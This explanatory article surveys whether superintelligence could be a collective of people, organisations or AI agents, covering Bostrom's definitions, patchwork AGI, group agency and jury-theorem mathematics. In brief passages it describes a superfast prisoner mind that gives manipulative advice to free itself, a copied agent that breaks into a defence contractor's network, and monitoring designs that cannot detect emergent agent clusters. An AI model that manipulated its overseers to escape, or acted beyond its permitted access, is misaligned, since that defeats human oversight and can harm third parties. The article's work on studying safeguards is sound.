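# Superintelligence as a collective or network rather than a single artificial mind

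## What counts as superintelligence without a single artificial mind

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance across virtually all domains of interest. Most people who write about it picture one machine with one mind, but others picture a collective, which could be a very large organisation, a network of people and computers, or a population of AI programs that work together. Some of these writers believe that a collective superintelligence already exists. Whether they are right depends largely on how the word is defined and which humans the system has to outperform.

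### The global brain

The idea is older than the computer. In the nineteenth century, the sociologist Herbert Spencer described society as an organism and wrote about its need for a nervous system. In the essays collected in *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells proposed a world encyclopedia that a global, university-like institution would keep constantly up to date, as a memory for the whole planet. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, wrote in 1945 of a coming "planetisation" of humanity, an irreversible tightening of social ties that would end in the noosphere, his word for a mind at the scale of the Earth. Later writers' views have ranged between Wells's improved reference work and Teilhard's new consciousness.

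Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in his 1982 book of that title. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) treated planetary society as a superorganism, a word the entomologist William Wheeler had used for ant colonies. In 1996 Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, and Johan Bollen published the first algorithms meant to make the World Wide Web collectively intelligent, treating pages as neurons and hyperlinks as synapses. Heylighen argued that the network was going through a "metasystem transition", in which separate systems start to work towards common goals and so form a more capable system one level up. The comparison with a brain doesn't provide a way to test whether the network solves problems better than its users do.

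Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied this tradition to superintelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The paper listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge said he would be surprised to see before 2005 or after 2030. Two were AI and biological improvement of the human brain. The other two need no separate artificial mind. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, or interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, an aim J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart had pursued since the early 1960s. He thought this was probably an easier route than AI alone, because the abilities that are hardest to design had already evolved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and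 a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The definition of superintelligence that most later writers use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it originally excluded organisations. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that would far outdo even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific originality, wisdom and social ability. The intellect could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because, in many fields, they do much worse than one brain. For example, he wrote, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

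Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps the core of this definition. Fitch quotes the later wording in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". But the book also divides superintelligence into three forms, one of which is collective.

The EA Forum glossary entry *Speed superintelligence* describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. In his essay, Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as his jailers. A year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the jailers' time, and within a few such years he could probably devise advice that sounded helpful and would incidentally set him free.

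A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. This claim can't be tested, and Einstein was not a superintelligence. Vinge makes the same point about speed, arguing that it is hard to believe a dog's mind run very fast would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog experience.

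A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes this definition from Bostrom's book. No agreed example exists. The nearest is a large company, which can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. According to AISafety.info, companies are strong cases of collective intelligence, meaning a group's ability to solve problems or make judgements better than its members do alone, but they fall well short of superintelligence.

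The word "current" in that definition sets a higher bar for collectives than for single minds. Bostrom compares a single superintelligent mind with human beings, but he compares a collective with the best systems of the early twenty-first century, including existing collectives. An organisation that outperformed every individual person at nearly everything would therefore still not qualify. He grants that humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors, and that today's level might seem close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. The double standard is practical, because without it present-day civilisation might already qualify and the term would no longer refer to a future event. But if something important happens once a system reaches a certain level of ability, one would expect it to happen whatever the system is made of, and a threshold that varies with the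 kind of system hides this.

How far the collective form differs from the other two is also open to argument. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that a collective can improve by adding members or organising them better, and that it does best on tasks that split into parts. However, it has the overhead of communication between its parts, and it cannot finish an indivisible piece of work faster than one member can. The guide therefore suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence should manage anything a collective can. It considers the counterexample that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches and benefit from this, but answers that one fast mind could adopt varied approaches in turn. That answer holds only if the fast mind can vary its approach as much as a mixed group does.

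Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence is suited to different tasks, but any of them could eventually build the others. He therefore expects all of them to be able to achieve the same things, even if indirectly.

### People, people with tools, and AI agents

People usually imagine a single artificial mind as having one memory, one set of goals, and parts that exchange information at computer speed. The debate covers three other kinds of system, each of which differs from this picture in a different way.

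Groups of people have none of these features. Their members keep separate memories, often want different things, and communicate through speech and writing, which are slow. AI Impacts' survey article *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that a human has no software that could move to other hardware and can't easily be split into separate cognitive modules, which limits what anyone can build out of people. But groups can develop cumulative culture, which is knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls this process the "cultural ratchet", a term from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. No individual has to reconstruct all of the accumulated knowledge, and a society's ability at any moment includes a great deal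 of work by earlier generations.

In a human-technology system, people and their tools, from writing to AI, form one problem-solving unit, and many of its parts are not minds. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the wider economy. They argue that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Their modern example is the "centaur", a mixed actor that may be one person directing many AI programs, one program serving many people, or a changing group of both. It is hard to say where this category ends, because even a person with a notebook is such a system. The ability belongs to the pair and shrinks when either part is missing.

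A society of AI agents can operate without people, at least for the length of a task. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, mentions agents that planned and hosted a live event, and a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Several agents that work on one task and can exchange messages form an agent team, and sources often call a large team a swarm. The agents in a team may hold different information and work at cross purposes, as human colleagues may, but they can also copy themselves in the middle of a job, hand subtasks to the copies and combine the results.

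Whether a system is a collective or a single mind depends partly on how tightly its parts are connected. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, Bostrom asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of a loosely integrated collective superintelligence and turn into "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect".

### Many copies of one model

Copying makes it hard to tell one agent from many, even in systems that exist today. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that lets its AI agent speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and one of the programs breaks into a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The answer matters a good deal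 to a court, because penalizing the wrong agent deters nobody.

Philosophers have not settled what counts as a single artificial mind either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) weighs the view that one persona, such as a chatbot's stable character, is a single mind across all the conversations in which it appears. One argument for this view is that the same underlying model sustains the same traits every time. However, the separate running copies, or instances, have no psychological connections with each other, and two of them can hold contradictory beliefs at the same moment. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's boundaries can be drawn coherently around the instance, the model or the persona. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six such framings, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the lineage and the collective of instances.

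An older paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a similar case with software copies of human brains. An employer could save a copy's state at its most productive hour and run that state as often as needed, which would create a large workforce with very little variety.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI* that a single artificial superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They add that identical instances, unlike the members of a human group, can share what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. The more the instances share in this way, the more the collective resembles a single mind.

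A group's ability probably depends less on the number of minds in it than on how they interact. A commenter on AISafety.info's article distinguishes merely parallel intelligence, where copies work without contact and gain only from random differences in what they try, from collective intelligence proper, where somebody or something organises the work. A thousand copies of a model could be either, depending on how their operator sets them up.

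### Three bars

"Better than humans" can mean at least three things for a collective, and they lie far apart.

The lowest standard for a collective is to outperform its own average member, and much of the favourable evidence concerns this comparison. AI Impacts, for instance, concludes from a preliminary look at the literature that individuals often do worse than groups of similar average intelligence. A group can meet this standard and still not be worth using, if one of its members would have done better alone.

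Beating the best member is harder, because the group has to add something that none of its members has. A trivia team can do this if one friend knows opera, another knows football, and the team accepts whichever answer seems most credible. Size does not guarantee it. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents as a group failed to outperform individual frontier models on complex reasoning. Those models are a stand-in for the group's best member, but the comparison still tests whether the group can outperform a strong individual.

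The highest bar is to outperform any human organisation, and Genewein and colleagues quantify it. An artificial superintelligence, as they define it, would at a minimum reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. It would also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. For a group of 20,000, this means surpassing 200,000 years of expert labour in a year or less. The system must do this on virtually all tasks, which rules out a program that is superhuman only at Go or at predicting protein structures.

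The definition fixes the experts' technology at 2010 because culture is cumulative. Better tools and textbooks let people do more, so a bar that refers simply to "humans" would keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, and no system could ever count as better than humans. The researchers considered a stricter alternative, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They rejected it, partly because it might set the bar far higher and partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would then have no role left.

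Their definition doesn't depend on how many parts the system has. It is based on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Because the score depends only on results, it applies in the same way to one program, a million programs or a government ministry.

A weight-guessing experiment shows how far apart the lowest and highest standards for superintelligence are. In a 1924 study that AI Impacts summarises, Gordon asked people to estimate an object's weight and compared their individual guesses with group averages. The group averages were more accurate than the average member's guess, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. But a set of scales would be more accurate still, and averaging guesses will not design a bridge or find a vaccine, which organisations of experts do regularly.

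The highest bar is the best that a large, well-coordinated human group could do with the tools of 2010, so no group limited to those tools can clear it, however large or well run. A present-day company or research field could clear it only by using what people have learned and built since then, including AI.

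## The arguments that superintelligence is or will be collective, and the objections

By that standard, nobody can yet identify a superintelligent company or research field. Some writers nevertheless call centuries-old institutions superintelligent, and others expect the first superintelligence to consist of many AI systems. Their reasons have little in common, so an objection that refutes one argument may not refute the others.

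### The claim that it already exists

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, believes that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, on the ground that they have capabilities people lack on their own. His lecture at Columbia University in December 2025 included markets as well. The argument is short:

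1. A system that can do what no human being can do alone is superintelligent.
2. Markets, democracies, companies and religions can do such things.
3. So superintelligence already exists.

It is hard to deny that institutions can do such things. One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers could not teach every line worker everything about making a car, so they had to guess which information mattered most. Workers who understood how their step fit into the whole process were better at improving it. Weyl thinks groups do this through common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't all realise that the others see it too until a child laughs aloud.

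The weak point is the criterion that a group is superintelligent if it can do what no member can do alone. A string quartet meets it, and so does a village that brings in a harvest. If every society counts as superintelligent, the word no longer describes anything unusual. The criterion also omits the breadth that Bostrom's definition requires, since a market that can't check a proof might still qualify by pricing copper better than any trader could.

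Weyl can reply that he means something else by intelligence. In the discussion after his Harvard talk, he said it matters less whether a system completes a task in a human-like way than whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic. He compared superintelligence to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, in which living things and their environment form one self-regulating system. A democracy may well be intelligent in this sense, but then "super" no longer means outperforming anybody, and his claim neither supports nor contradicts forecasts of systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

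A 2026 paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, similarly argues that a distributed AI superintelligence already exists, because the whole ecosystem gains capabilities that no single model has as models and agents multiply and coordinate. The paper attributes this to properties of machines, such as ease of copying, speed and very large memory, which amplify even ordinary intelligence. Its criterion is the same as Weyl's, with "model" in place of "human being", and is just as easy to meet, since two models with different skills would qualify.

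The RAND argument also depends on the agents coordinating, and on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, they mostly didn't. *Superminds Test* found that most posts there got no response and that many replies were generic or beside the point. The agents rarely pieced together information spread among them and often failed at trivial coordination tasks. Nobody had organised these agents for a job, so the result is evidence against the idea that a large unorganised population becomes superintelligent by growing, but not against organised teams of agents. RAND's practical warning still holds, because millions of agents and freely downloadable models can do harm that rules for a few leading laboratories wouldn't cover, whether or not they count as a superintelligence together.

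### Whether companies are wide but not deep

Companies are a harder case than villages, because they design aircraft and microchips. The usual objection to calling them superintelligent is that they can do many human-sized pieces of thinking at once but can't have a thought that is too difficult for every one of their members. AISafety.info, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Scott Alexander all take this view. A company will never write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hires, and no committee will play great chess at one second per move.

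Groups produce results that no member could have produced alone, and that sometimes hardly any member fully understands. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, took roughly a hundred mathematicians and many thousands of pages, but each step was small enough for one person to understand. The objection therefore holds for problems that cannot be divided into such steps, and nobody knows how many important problems are of this kind.

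Einstein's general relativity, AISafety.info's example of such a problem, is a less clear example than it looks, because other people's work gave Einstein the time and much of the material he needed. His friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, introduced him to the necessary geometry. Genewein and colleagues add that he could not have derived the theory if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive, even with all the relevant earlier texts. This does not mean that a committee could have had the idea.

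Some who expect collective superintelligence accept the objection about depth. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) writes that doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than having two ordinary people work together, because the parts of a single brain evolved to work together. He adds that people can improve how they coordinate much more easily than how their brains work. The objection also has less force against collectives of AIs, whose members need not have human-sized minds. AISafety.info itself says that AI systems may one day think exceptional thoughts at high speed and in great numbers.

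### The argument from history

Evans and colleagues argue that the next large rise in intelligence will be social because all the earlier ones were. Each earlier "intelligence explosion", they say, produced a new social unit of thought without changing the individual brain. Language made cumulative culture possible, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved coordination into institutions with longer time horizons than any of their members. Developers now train AI models on the writing this history produced. If AI follows the same path, the next rise will come from billions of people and even more AI agents, and intelligence will grow the way a city does. They call the prospect of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

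This is an inference from a few cases, and the oldest is doubtful. Evans and colleagues cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar for the claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. But Dunbar's work relates group size to the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Even if group life made primates more intelligent, it did so by improving individual brains.

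Writing and bureaucracy fit the pattern much better, but those gains were social because nobody could enlarge a human brain, so organising more people was the only way to get more thinking done. AI engineers have another option, which is to enlarge the model. The Sumerian scribe's accounts were better than he was at managing grain, but he could do many other things that they could not, so the example supports a claim about one task and not about general intelligence.

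Evans and colleagues also cite evidence from AI. Reasoning models rewarded only for accuracy begin to simulate debates between different viewpoints, but these debates take place inside a single model. If such a model counts as a society, a much larger one would too, and the prediction that superintelligence will be collective would no longer rule out the single giant mind that Evans and colleagues reject.

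Ngo uses the same history to make a narrower point about power. He writes that the problem, from the chimpanzees' perspective, was that millions of humans went through cultural evolution together, not that one human was clever enough to take over the world. This explains well why one member's ability can be a poor guide to what a population will do. But it doesn't separate the effect of larger brains from the effect of living in groups, since chimpanzees also live in groups and human brains are about three times the size of theirs.

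The network scientist Petter Holme objects to the whole method of reasoning from human groups to AI agents. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to Evans and his colleagues, he points out that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity, and mentions public debates about AI and the diminishing returns of academic science. He suggests that a surplus of collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present knowledge, but that the two forces may now cancel out, so that agents trained on that knowledge would reach the same limit. Holme doesn't measure either force and says that nobody knows which account is true. His better point is that the analogy may not last, because commercial pressure could soon make AI agents so unlike people that human history would no longer be a guide to what groups of them can do.

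### General ability spread over many systems

The next argument is based on how people build and buy AI, so it does not depend on the analogy with human history. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most of the argument's supporters see AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that people mostly want AI to carry out particular tasks, such as translation or image recognition, and he calls each of these functions a service. Designing, testing and upgrading AI systems are also tasks. Once AI automates them, some services can develop new ones, and the system as a whole can learn to do any task, even though no single service can do them all. A translation service would benefit from deep knowledge of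 history, psychology and chemistry, but it only has to produce a text, so it needs no long-term plans. AI would improve through work across the industry rather than through one agent modifying itself, and Drexler saw little reason to build such an agent. He still describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, turn this into a hypothesis about how AGI might first appear, which they call patchwork AGI. Their reasoning is roughly this:

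1. Doing everything people do takes many different skills, and no single AI agent has them all.
2. Agents differ in their tools, training and surrounding software, so their skills complement each other.
3. For most tasks a cheap specialist is better value than the most capable general model.
4. Shared communication standards let agents find each other and pass on work.
5. So general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

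They illustrate this with a financial report that none of the four agents involved could produce alone. One agent plans the work and sends a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse trends, and the first then writes the summary. A larger network might gain such abilities slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces better software for dividing up tasks. This might also happen with nobody in charge, if agents buy skills from each other. Humans could do narrow or physical jobs in the network, and Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, provided that the agents set the objectives.

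How soon any of this might happen depends on the cost of putting agents to work. The network stays sparse if that cost remains high, but it could grow faster than its safety measures if common standards bring the cost close to zero.

The premise about patchy skills has become outdated fastest. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not handle three-hour software tasks. Genewein and colleagues now list a 500,000-line program translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. They also say that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the members are general models with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. This weakens the case for a patchwork of complementary specialists, but a collective of generalists remains possible.

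The economic premise has mixed support. Businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. But the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) observe in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that the industry's products, benchmarks and plans all centre on single, general models. They regret this focus, so they have no motive to exaggerate it.

*Position* (2026) supports the same conclusion on more theoretical grounds. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method does best on every conceivable problem, and argues for systems that route each task to a suitable agent. But a router together with its agents is also a method, so the theorem applies to it too. If a network outperforms one large model on the problems people actually have, the reason must lie in those problems and in how each system learns.

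*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would be general intelligence, because human ability is itself mostly a collection of narrow, brittle expertise. That may be right for tasks that already have an expert. The system's performance on a new kind of task depends on whether it can produce a new expert. Drexler assigns that job to services that develop other services.

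Unlike Drexler's services, each member of Ngo's collective is generally intelligent. He expects developers who have trained an AGI to make many copies of it and let them share what they learn, because the developers will want more work done. The copies would start out much alike, could change roles, and might each have large-scale goals. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar route from AGI to superintelligence, through automated companies or through markets in which AGIs trade. They point out that an AGI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, which would remove many layers of management. They consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models gains anything beyond parallel work.

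A collective whose members are copies may act as one mind. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that copies of one base model are less likely to have conflicting aims, but this also makes them less of a collective. Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's essay, doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and many. He proposes cutting every cable between two sets of computers and counting them as two agents if both sides still pursue goals.

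Drexler replies that a system of services need not behave as one agent even if every part is rational. There is no standard way to add up the preferences of different agents, and agents that compete or criticise each other's proposals do not maximise a common goal. A user can also consult one service and then its rival, which is impossible with a single agent. He concedes, however, that someone could combine services into a single agent, and that evolutionary pressure could produce one without anyone intending it. His argument therefore establishes only that a collective can avoid becoming a single agent.

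### The argument from diversity

Singer and Garzino Demo expect superintelligence to be collective for a different reason. Hard problems, they say, are full of promising ideas that lead nowhere, and nobody can identify these in advance. A single investigator, human or artificial, has a characteristic way of searching and gets stuck in particular places. Investigators who reason differently get stuck in different places and can build on each other's partial results. They conclude that the deepest breakthroughs should come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than one superintelligent agent. They rely partly on mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page and partly on the history of science.

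Their best historical case is the peptic ulcer. For decades doctors disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters carried on, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for a bacterial cause. Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that a more uniform profession might have lost the right answer altogether. But the same history supports Holme, since a large and well-trained profession followed one misleading study for thirty years. The case is also a success chosen in hindsight, and judging whether dissent helps on average would require also counting the dissenters who were wrong.

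Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diversity also helps, because accuracy and originality often conflict. The Wright brothers could pursue powered flight while most of their contemporaries followed the evidence, which was discouraging. An AI community could likewise have some models do speculative work and others check it. Singer and Garzino Demo expect this to cause much less trouble among machines than among people, since models that disagree do not come to dislike each other.

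They would not accept much of what the industry calls a group. Many leading models contain "experts", sub-networks that handle different parts of the input, but developers train these together on one objective, so they share blind spots. A model that criticises its own answer has the same problem, because the same training produced both the mistake and the criticism. Yet they also say that one model can provide useful diversity if a user instructs one copy to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. These views are hard to reconcile fully. If instructions alone can produce enough diversity, one model can contain the group. Otherwise, the case for a collective depends on models with different data or designs.

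Even if the team is truly diverse, Singer and Garzino Demo's argument does not fully support their conclusion. They give good reasons to expect a varied team to do better than one of its members working alone, but they do not compare the team with a single system that has the same total computing power and can change its approach as it works. A company that wants scientific discoveries could still reasonably follow their advice, since it has to choose between systems that exist.

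### When a group is an agent

A collective can be very capable without having goals. A market, for example, finds prices that no trader could work out, but it has no plan. It therefore matters whether a collective is also a group agent, meaning one that can itself be said to hold beliefs and goals and to act on them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Christian List's account of group agency as the most systematic recent one. List holds that social scientists could not make sense of some collectives without treating them as goal-directed agents. The typology also cautions that talk of a company's beliefs might be mere shorthand for what its members believe, because a company has no conscious mind in which beliefs and intentions could reside, as a person does.

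List and Philip Pettit's discursive dilemma is an argument that talk of a group's beliefs can't always be shorthand for talk of its members' beliefs. Suppose three directors have to decide whether their company should recall a heater. They agree that it should if, and only if, the heater has a fault and that kind of fault could start a fire.

| | Is there a fault? | Could such a fault start a fire? | Recall the heater? |
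|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority inconsistently accepts both reasons for a recall and rejects the recall. List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. For connected questions like these, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows every consistent combination of members' views, gives each member equal weight and treats every question the same way.

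A company that has to justify its decisions therefore cannot always follow the majority on every question. It could vote only on the two reasons and let the decision follow, but it would then recall the heater even though two of its three directors think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has judgements of its own. These depend entirely on the members' votes, but knowing what most members think about a question is not enough to know the group's judgement on it.

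This explains how a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, but not how to recognise a group agent from outside. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a behavioural test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Under this test, a group is a collective agent to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single agent that rationally pursues a goal. This simple one-agent model must also give the same predictions as the detailed model of all the members under interventions, that is, when someone changes the members' circumstances or preferences.

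One of their examples is a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximises only the predicted reward, and the critic maximises only the accuracy of its predictions, so neither part aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, a model with a single reward-maximising agent is still a correct simplification of the pair, so the pair as a whole has a goal that neither part has.

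They then measured how well the description fits simulated countries, using five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. A citizen's satisfaction is *aq − bq² − dQ²*, where Q is the world's total pollution and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers changed how much citizens liked pollution, as a tax might, and worked out the new equilibrium, in which no voter could gain by voting differently. They also predicted the outcome by treating each country as a single agent with a satisfaction formula of the same form.

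Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters so that honesty is their best strategy, the five-agent model cut the prediction error by 95.0% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. When each country took the median vote, the model cut the error by 88.6%. When each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 9.3% larger than with no model. So the same citizens can form something close to an agent or nothing like one, depending on how they make decisions. The simulation is very simple, and each country decides only one number, so the contradictions of the discursive dilemma can't arise. The model may also have failed in the random-citizen case partly because a randomly chosen citizen's decision is hard to predict.

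Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that partly supports Drexler. If the parts of a system never adapt their behaviour to changes in how the rest of it works, then under certain conditions the whole can't be an agent in any interesting sense. A collection of fixed services could meet this requirement, but agents that keep learning from each other do not.

### Institutions or the training of one model

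Most of these writers conclude that safety depends more on institutions than on the character of any one model. Weyl wants people to treat AI as part of a problem of democratic design. Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment", which would give AI agents well-defined roles. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are roles of this kind, whoever fills them. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, for example, and the judiciary's AI might check the executive's. Evans and colleagues think the standard method of training a model on human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child and can't scale to billions of agents.

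The main reason to look beyond single models, given in *Institutional AI* (2026), is that a system of only compliant agents can still behave unsafely because of how they influence each other. This is plausible, since depositors in a bank run can each act sensibly and still bring down the bank. Testing each model separately is therefore not enough, whether or not superintelligence turns out to be collective. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues that even a single AGI would need institutions around it once it had to deal with other agents and with people.

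Training can matter just as much for a collective as for a single system. Developers train a model once and every copy inherits the result, so having many agents does not prevent developers from training them. If most members of a collective are copies of a few models, one flaw in training affects many members. This also weakens checks and balances, because an auditor that runs on the same model as the company it audits may miss the same problems. Ngo adds that a collective could be harder to correct than a single system, because it is difficult to work out which member deserves credit or blame for a joint result.

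Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards for both individual agents and the system they form. Their plan has four layers: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and a person would have to approve any action that affected the outside world. But they worry most about a patchwork of agents that nobody designs. A controlled market protects people only if the agents' owners agree to use it, and the open internet will often be cheaper.

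Somebody would also have to notice that a patchwork AGI had formed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of them can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents with unusually heavy traffic among them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes a design that monitors individual agents and pairs of agents, and acknowledges that the design cannot detect such a cluster.

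## Mathematical results on when a group outperforms its members

Whether a group can solve problems that none of its members can solve alone is partly a mathematical question. Mathematicians began with the more modest question of whether a group can be more reliable than its members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

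Suppose that *n* voters, an odd number, are each independently right with probability *p*. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is *C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*, where *C(n,k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. The majority's chance of being right is the sum of these terms over every *k* greater than *n*/2. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. On average about 61 of the 101 voters are right, and the majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With voters who are right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

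The voters needn't be equally accurate, but if they aren't, the best of them may do better than the group. If three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so anyone who knew which voter was best would do better to follow that voter alone.

Even an ideal panel will often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases, so a split does not mean that voting has failed. Unanimity is very strong evidence if the advisers are independent, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

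### Shared errors and copies of one model

People who read the same newspapers often make the same mistakes, and so do AI models that learned from the same text. The correlation *ρ* measures this. It is 0 if one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if their errors always coincide. When *n* judges' errors each have variance *σ²* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error of their average has variance *σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n*. For independent judges it would be *σ²/n*. The group is therefore worth only this many independent judges:

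*n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.1, ten judges are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so no crowd at this correlation is equivalent to more than ten independent judges.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) treat copies of one AI model as independent once the question is fixed. The copies' results are still correlated across questions, because the same questions are hard for every copy. As the number of copies grows, the majority answer to each question becomes the one the model gives most often. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single copy is right 60% of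 the time, but a majority vote of very many copies is right only on the first half, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Another model might be right 75% of the time on four fifths of the questions and never on the rest. It has the same average accuracy and the same correlation (0.375), but a majority vote of very many copies is right 80% of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested thirteen freely downloadable models on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The correlation between copies was 0.64 to 0.93, so thirty copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. When copies answered without consulting each other, going from two to thirty raised the accuracy of the vote by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of the five sets. On one set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, while at least one of thirty copies was right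 on 54% of the problems. These were small models, and most of them had to answer before giving any reasoning. The two that reasoned first gained more from voting, 2.8 and 7.2 points with thirty copies, so the figures for the strongest current models may well be different. But adding copies cannot correct the vote on a question where the model's most common answer is wrong.

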